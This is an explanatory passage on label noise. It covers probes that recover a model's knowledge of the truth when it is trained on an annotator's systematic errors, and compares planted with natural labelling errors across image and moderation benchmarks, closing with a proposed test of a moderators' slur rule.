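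They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true item higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The floor was the score of probes trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling was the score of probes trained on Alice's labels in Alice's prompts. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap between the two. The model had evidently learned what Bob would say without losing the information needed to answer correctly.

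In a harder test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best type of probe still recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. It recovered 86% on the task with negation words but only 40% on science questions.

### Finding the right probe

The choice of layer made a large difference. Probes on middle layers mostly kept tracking the truth in Bob's prompts, while probes on later layers sometimes switched to tracking the model's wrong output. In Alice's prompts, the truth and the output are the same, so we can't tell from a probe's accuracy there which one it tracks. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer on which a probe did nearly as well as on the best layer. This rule worked for these models but may not work for others.

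They also tried probes that need almost no labels. One method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a signal whose probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to one. It recovered 54% of the gap with Alice's easy questions, but only 15% with everyone's questions, the setup its inventors intended. The condition still holds if true and false are swapped, so somebody has to supply labels to say which is which. A consistent false belief also satisfies the condition.

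The way Mallen and colleagues made the models may have helped the probes. In most experiments, they changed the pretrained models only slightly, through a small set of added weights. Retraining all the weights lowered the best probe's recovery on the harder test from 76% to 69%, averaged over all but the largest model. Varying the wording of the prompts lowered average recovery across all probe types from 63% to 41% in the one model they tested this way.

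### When there is no Alice

The 89% figure depends on having a set of prompts whose labels are known to be correct. Fine-tuning also taught the models the right answers in Alice's prompts alongside the wrong ones in Bob's, so a model trained only on Bob's labels might keep less of its earlier knowledge.

The probes also followed the labels they were trained on. When Mallen and colleagues trained them on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts and applied them to Alice's prompts, where the model's output was correct, the probes again failed to track that output. A platform that trained a probe on the slur-marking moderators' labels should therefore expect the probe to learn the slur rule.

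If the careful moderators' labels include their names, the platform has something close to Alice's prompts. It can train one model on everyone's labels with the moderator's name in each prompt, then train a probe on the examples the careful moderators labeled. The platform still needs reference labels to know which moderators are careful.

If every moderator follows the slur rule, the platform could train the probe only on comments without slurs, where the moderators are mostly right, and hope that it also works on comments with slurs. But on the training comments, "this is toxic" and "a moderator would call this toxic" are nearly always both true or both false, so the probe could learn either one. The platform would need reference labels on comments that quote slurs to tell which it had learned.

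## Do results from planted conflicts hold for natural disagreement?

Mallen and colleagues knew exactly when Bob was wrong because they had written his rule. In many experiments on patterned errors, researchers likewise start from correct labels, alter some according to a rule, and see what a model learns. A few studies also include labels that people got wrong on their own. These studies suggest that tests with planted errors can predict which of several similar methods will do best on natural errors, but tend to exaggerate how much that method will help. Comparisons between methods that work in different ways carry over less reliably.

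### What planting fixes and what it leaves out

Experimenters who plant a conflict choose the truth, the error rate, the error pattern and the source. They can change one of these while holding the others constant, which is seldom possible with natural data. Krestnikov, for example, had to generate both random and coherent errors to compare them at the same rate.

Natural errors are more common on hard items, but many planted errors ignore difficulty, even in designs researchers call "instance-dependent". In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) gave each image a randomly drawn probability of being mislabelled, close to a chosen average, and used a classifier to pick a plausible wrong class. The image therefore affects which wrong label it gets, but an easy image is as likely to be mislabelled as a hard one.

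The difference matters because a model learns the share of each label among similar items. Suppose 34% of the labels on harmless comments that quote a slur are "toxic". If the errors are spread evenly over these comments, "not toxic" remains the most common label in every group of similar comments, and the model gets them all right. But suppose half of the comments are too short to show what the writer meant, and moderators mark 60% of those as toxic and only 8% of the longer ones. The average is still 34%, but the model gets every short comment wrong.

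Planted sources also tend to err independently, whereas real people can make the same mistake without communicating. Herde, Huseljic and Sick (2023), in *Multi-annotator Deep Learning*, give the example of eight annotators who separately label a photograph of a jaguar. The annotators fall into groups with similar habits, and the majority incorrectly votes "leopard".

Simulated annotators commonly label every item or a random share of them, but on a real platform, people come and go, and some label thousands of comments while others label a handful. People also get tired or lose interest. Herde and colleagues list both as causes of error, although their framework assumes that each annotator's performance stays constant over time.

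Researchers can plant an error only when an item has a single correct label to change, so this method can't produce a comment that could reasonably be labeled either "toxic" or "not toxic." In the synthetic test of NUTMEG, everyone in a group shared one true answer, but people in real groups did not.

Finally, a planted rule is usually more consistent than a human habit. A moderator who follows the slur rule will sometimes make an exception. A planted rule can therefore make copying look easier than it is with human habits, as with the errors that Burns and colleagues planted in the longest questions.

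### Early comparisons

In *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (2020), Jiang, Huang and colleagues controlled the rate of natural errors by replacing up to 80% of correctly labelled images with wrongly labelled ones from web searches. Networks trained on these web errors generalised much better than networks trained on randomly flipped labels. However, the experiment changed the images as well as the labels, and a wrongly labelled web image may belong to none of the dataset's classes.

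In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes. The resulting datasets are CIFAR-10N, with three human labels per image, and CIFAR-100N, with one. The researchers found that people's errors depended on the particular image as well as its class.

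A single worker's labels in CIFAR-10N are wrong about 17–18% of the time. Researchers often use a harder version called "Worst", which uses a wrong label whenever any of an image's three workers gave one, raising the error rate to about 40%. People made each of these mistakes, but no worker or group of workers produced labels this bad. CIFAR-100N also has an error rate of about 40%, without selecting for wrong labels.

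### Human errors on the same photographs

These datasets allow a fairly direct comparison, because researchers can plant errors in the same images at a similar rate. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (Hu and Ma, 2026) tested 15 loss functions this way. Most were robust losses, which limit how much an improbable label can influence the model.

The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test images for ordinary cross-entropy and two robust losses when about 40% of training labels are wrong. Generalised cross-entropy (GCE) is an older method, and BQF is one of two methods that Hu and Ma propose. The planted errors either are spread evenly over the wrong classes or depend on the image.

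| Dataset | Source of errors | Cross-entropy (%) | GCE (%) | BQF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Planted, evenly spread | 58.1 | 82.3 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Planted, image-dependent | 57.9 | 79.9 | 86.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Human ("Worst") | 61.8 | 75.3 | 81.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Planted, evenly spread | 40.0 | 57.5 | 64.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Planted, image-dependent | 41.9 | 58.0 | 64.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Human | 49.7 | 51.6 | 59.8 |

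The 15 losses rank almost the same with image-dependent planted errors as with human errors. The rank correlation is 0.97 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on CIFAR-100, so a team that used the planted results to choose a loss function would have made a good choice for the human errors too.

The size of the benefit was much less stable. BQF's lead over cross-entropy fell from 28.8 points with image-dependent planted errors to 19.9 with human errors on CIFAR-10, and from 22.1 to 10.1 on CIFAR-100. GCE's lead on CIFAR-100 fell from 16 points to 2. Human errors did less damage to ordinary training than planted ones, but were harder for the robust losses to overcome.

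A likely reason is that people mislabel confusing images. Clear images mostly keep their correct labels, which helps ordinary training. The wrong labels on confusing images look plausible, so a method that discounts improbable labels discounts fewer of them.

All 15 methods work by changing the loss function, so the stable ranking is weak evidence about methods that use a different strategy, such as removing suspicious examples.

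### When the ranking changes

Ma and colleagues compared a wider range of methods and found larger changes in their ranking. They planted errors in four sets of medical images at rates of 20%, 50% and 90%, and used three other sets with their existing labels. One of these, DRTiD, contains retinal photographs that community health workers graded for diabetic eye disease, with expert consensus as the reference. Kaggle DR+ is a larger collection of the same kind. CheXpert contains chest X-rays, with training labels that software extracted from radiologists' reports.

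The next table shows the average accuracy of some of the methods over the last five passes through the data. SCE is a robust loss, and CDR restrains the parts of a network that mainly fit wrong labels. In Co-teaching, two networks train side by side, and each picks low-loss examples for the other. DISC and DivideMix also try to separate correct labels from wrong ones, but they keep the images whose labels seem wrong and relabel them with the model's own predictions.

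| Method | PathMNIST, 50% planted (%) | DermaMNIST, 20% planted (%) | Kaggle DR+, natural (%) | CheXpert, natural (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 56.5 | 80.0 | 65.6 | 37.1 |
| SCE | 56.2 | 77.4 | 65.9 | 40.5 |
| CDR | 59.1 | 82.0 | 67.9 | 38.0 |
| Co-teaching | 86.5 | 73.1 | 62.4 | 35.3 |
| DISC | 82.1 | 79.5 | 54.0 | 31.4 |
| DivideMix | 82.4 | 66.7 | 54.0 | 21.2 |

On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images with roughly balanced classes, Co-teaching beat ordinary training by 30 points. On the two sets with natural labels, it did 2 to 3 points worse than ordinary training, and DivideMix did 12 and 16 points worse. The paper's text and table disagree about DRTiD, so the other two sets are safer evidence. Ma and colleagues conclude that methods that do well on planted errors often fail on real ones.

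But the planted and natural errors are in different datasets, which also differ in their images, class balance and error rates. Results on DermaMNIST, a set of skin images dominated by one class, suggest that these differences matter. With 20% planted errors, Co-teaching and DivideMix did worse than ordinary training and CDR did best, similar to the results on Kaggle DR+. So at least part of the reversal can occur without natural errors.

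Rare classes explain much of the failure on DermaMNIST. A network learns them slowly, so even their correctly labelled images have a high loss at first. Early in training, Co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled image of two rare classes and ended with zero accuracy on both. To isolate the effect, Ma and colleagues removed images from PathMNIST until its largest class had 100 times as many as its smallest. With 20% planted errors, Co-teaching and DISC still beat ordinary training overall, but did worse on the rare classes.

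The results also depend on when training stops. If a team keeps the version of the model that scores best on a validation set with noisy labels, SCE slightly beats Co-teaching on PathMNIST, at 90.4% against 89.6%, and DivideMix rises to 67.4% on Kaggle DR+, about level with ordinary training at 67.2%. Some of the apparent gap between planted and natural errors therefore comes from methods that get worse late in training.

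CheXpert's training labels count uncertain findings as negative, while its test labels count findings that are uncertain but likely as positive. Part of what looks like labelling error is therefore a conflict between two rules, and the errors that Ma and colleagues planted include nothing comparable.

### Two ways to plant the same number of errors

Planted designs can also give different results from each other. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) compares two ways to generate wrong labels for CIFAR-10. In an existing benchmark, imperfect classifiers label clean images. In the new one, CILN, four classifiers label images that the researchers have degraded, for example by adding snow or lowering the contrast. Both take each image's label from one randomly chosen classifier.

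The table shows accuracy on clean test images for models trained on the original, undegraded photographs with these labels.

| How the errors arose | Wrong labels (%) | Ordinary training (%) | Co-teaching (%) | DivideMix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect classifiers | 19.4 | 79.1 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
| Snow | 19.4 | 78.9 | 84.3 | 67.6 |
| Imperfect classifiers | 47.8 | 63.3 | 65.8 | 57.8 |
| Low contrast | 47.3 | 59.1 | 42.8 | 45.2 |
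| Random pixel noise | 49.2 | 60.6 | 44.9 | 45.8 |

The two designs lead to the same conclusions when about 19% of labels are wrong. Near 48%, Co-teaching is the best method under one design and the worst under the other.

This happened because the errors were concentrated in one class. Under low contrast, the classifiers called many different animals and objects "cat". The share of images with that label rose by 19 percentage points, and only 26% of the images labelled "cat" were cats. With the imperfect classifiers, "truck" grew most, by only 8 points. Concentrated errors are easy to learn and have a low loss, so methods that trust low-loss examples keep them. Co-teaching did nearly as badly when Islam and colleagues used only images that all four classifiers had labelled correctly before the degradation, so the failure does not depend on images that were ambiguous from the start.

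Islam and colleagues tested which design is closer to human error by comparing both with CIFAR-10H, a dataset that records how people's labels for each image are distributed. They used total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. CILN's low-contrast labels scored 0.49, and labels from imperfect classifiers with a similar error rate scored 0.74. CILN's light-frost labels, 10% of which were wrong, scored 0.13. CILN's labels are closer to human ones, but neither design is close at the error rates where the methods' results diverge. The study shows that the error rate alone does not determine how the methods rank, but because no model was trained on human labels, it cannot show which design's ranking would hold for people's mistakes.

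### Natural labels from selected annotators

Some experiments fall between planted and natural conflicts. The natural-label tests of REALM, the method that learns how far to trust each annotator, used labels from real people, but not from a typical group. For WikiAttack, Ghiasvand and colleagues kept the 150 workers who agreed most with the reference and the 150 who agreed least, out of 4,048, and left out the 93% in between. They did the same for the other datasets, keeping 300 of 4,301 for WikiToxicity, 40 of 203 for SentPolarity and 20 of 82 for GoEmotions.

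Every mistake in these pools is real, but the spread of annotator quality is artificial. A pool of very good and very bad annotators is ideal for a method designed to tell them apart. A platform that trains and screens its moderators would probably get a result closer to the tie on GoEmotions, whose raters were trained, than to the large gains on WikiAttack.

Selecting workers at the extremes also selects for luck, especially among those who have labelled few comments. A worker who is right 80% of the time has an 11% chance of labelling ten out of ten comments correctly. If all 4,048 workers were equally accurate at 80% and had labelled ten comments each, more than 400 would have a perfect record, enough to fill all 150 places at the top by luck alone.

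Which annotators are in the pool can also change how methods rank. When Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated one good annotator and two who were nearly always wrong, all labelling every question, Dawid-Skene came last on all five datasets. When the simulated accuracies were 90%, 50% and 10%, it initially beat REALM on four of the five, though REALM overtook it on most of them with longer training. On real labels, with the 250-million-parameter model, Dawid-Skene came second to REALM on two of the three datasets with varied annotators. Its failure in the first simulation was therefore due more to the bad majority than to any difference between planted and natural errors.

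A more informative test would start with all the annotators, or a random sample of them, and repeat the comparison with increasingly extreme selections. This would show how much of a method's advantage depends on the selection.

### A planted test of the slur rule

The platform could test whether planted errors are a good guide to its own moderators' errors by comparing the two on the same comments. Suppose it has 20,000 expert-labelled comments in the same proportions as before, so 2,000 are harmless comments that quote a slur. Ten simulated moderators share the work, with three labelling each comment, and each moderator gets 5% of labels wrong by accident.

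The experimenters first plant the slur rule in one moderator, who follows it on 25%, 50% or 100% of comments with a slur. They then plant it in three moderators and in six. Each version needs controls with the same total number of errors, because otherwise any damage could come from more wrong labels alone.

One control spreads each affected moderator's errors at random over all comments. A second keeps the moderator's confusion matrix, so the moderator still marks 24% of harmless comments as toxic, but chooses those comments at random. The second control is necessary because the slur rule also changes the balance between false positives and false negatives. The table shows the share of "toxic" labels on harmless comments that quote a slur when the affected moderators always follow the rule.

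| Moderators affected | Wrong labels overall | Slur rule | Random errors, same matrix | Random errors, all comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 5.8% | 14.5% | 6.9% | 5.8% |
| 3 of 10 | 7.4% | 33.5% | 10.7% | 7.4% |
| 6 of 10 | 9.8% | 62.0% | 16.4% | 9.8% |

The experimenters can separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of the number of people who make them by comparing three moderators who always follow the rule with six who follow it half the time. In both cases, 33.5% of the labels on quoted slurs are "toxic", so ordinary training has the same target. The cases do differ for methods that estimate each moderator's reliability, and any change in those methods' results comes from how the errors are distributed among the moderators.

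The score should count every possible error. With two labels, it can be the probability the model gives to "toxic" on a harmless comment. If moderators choose between several kinds of violation, it should be the total probability of all the wrong labels, because comparing the right label with one wrong label at a time exaggerates how strongly the model favors the right label. Experimenters should report results separately for toxic and harmless comments, with and without slurs. The baseline for each group is the share of its training labels that are "toxic". If 62% of the training labels for quoted slurs are "toxic" and a pretrained model gives such comments a 40% probability of being toxic, it has reproduced only part of the error. With 400 held-out quotations, the standard error of the model's misclassification rate is at most 2.5 percentage points. Several training runs would show how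 much the results vary by chance.

### Repeating the test on unaltered labels

In the second half of the experiment, the platform trains a model on its real moderators' unaltered labels for the same comments. Experts who have not seen those labels and did not train the moderators provide the reference labels. They also mark comments that have more than one defensible label, so that the platform can score the model on those against the spread of expert opinion.

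The experimenters then make a new planted version that matches the natural one as closely as possible. It should have the same share of "toxic" labels in each of the four groups of comments and the same number of labels from each moderator. They can check how far errors depend on the individual comment with a measure from Islam and colleagues:

(1/N) Σ ‖pᵢ − p̄ₖ‖²,

where N is the number of items, pᵢ is the list of probabilities that item i receives each label, and p̄ₖ is the average of these lists over the items in its class k. The measure is zero if errors depend only on the class. The slur-marking moderator scores 0.145, while a colleague with the same confusion matrix and random errors scores zero, so the measure detects a pattern that the matrix hides. Estimating it from natural labels takes many labels per comment, since a single label makes every probability look like 0 or 1.

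The clearest sign that the planted version misleads would be that the methods rank differently on the natural labels, by more than the variation between runs. For example, using separate matrices for comments with and without slurs might beat discarding the slur-marking moderators' labels in the planted version but lose to it on the natural labels.

The ranking of methods could also stay the same while the gain shrinks, as it did in Hu and Ma's comparison. The planted test would then still identify the best method, but it would not show whether that method is worth using.

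A third warning sign would be a model that misclassifies many more quoted slurs after training on natural labels than after training on planted ones, even though the share of "toxic" labels is the same. The example of short and long comments would produce this result. To test whether difficulty explains the gap, the experimenters can shuffle the natural labels among harmless comments that quote a slur, which keeps the error rate but breaks the link between errors and difficulty. If the shuffled labels give the same result as the planted ones, the planted version failed because it ignored difficulty.

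If the method that fails uses the moderators' identities, the experimenters can instead shuffle each moderator's labels among the comments that the moderator labelled in each group. This keeps each moderator's error rate in the group but removes the link between errors and difficulty, and any other tendency for particular moderators to err on the same comments. If neither shuffle reproduces the planted result, the experimenters should next check the comments for which the experts accepted both labels, because there the method may be "correcting" moderators who were not wrong.
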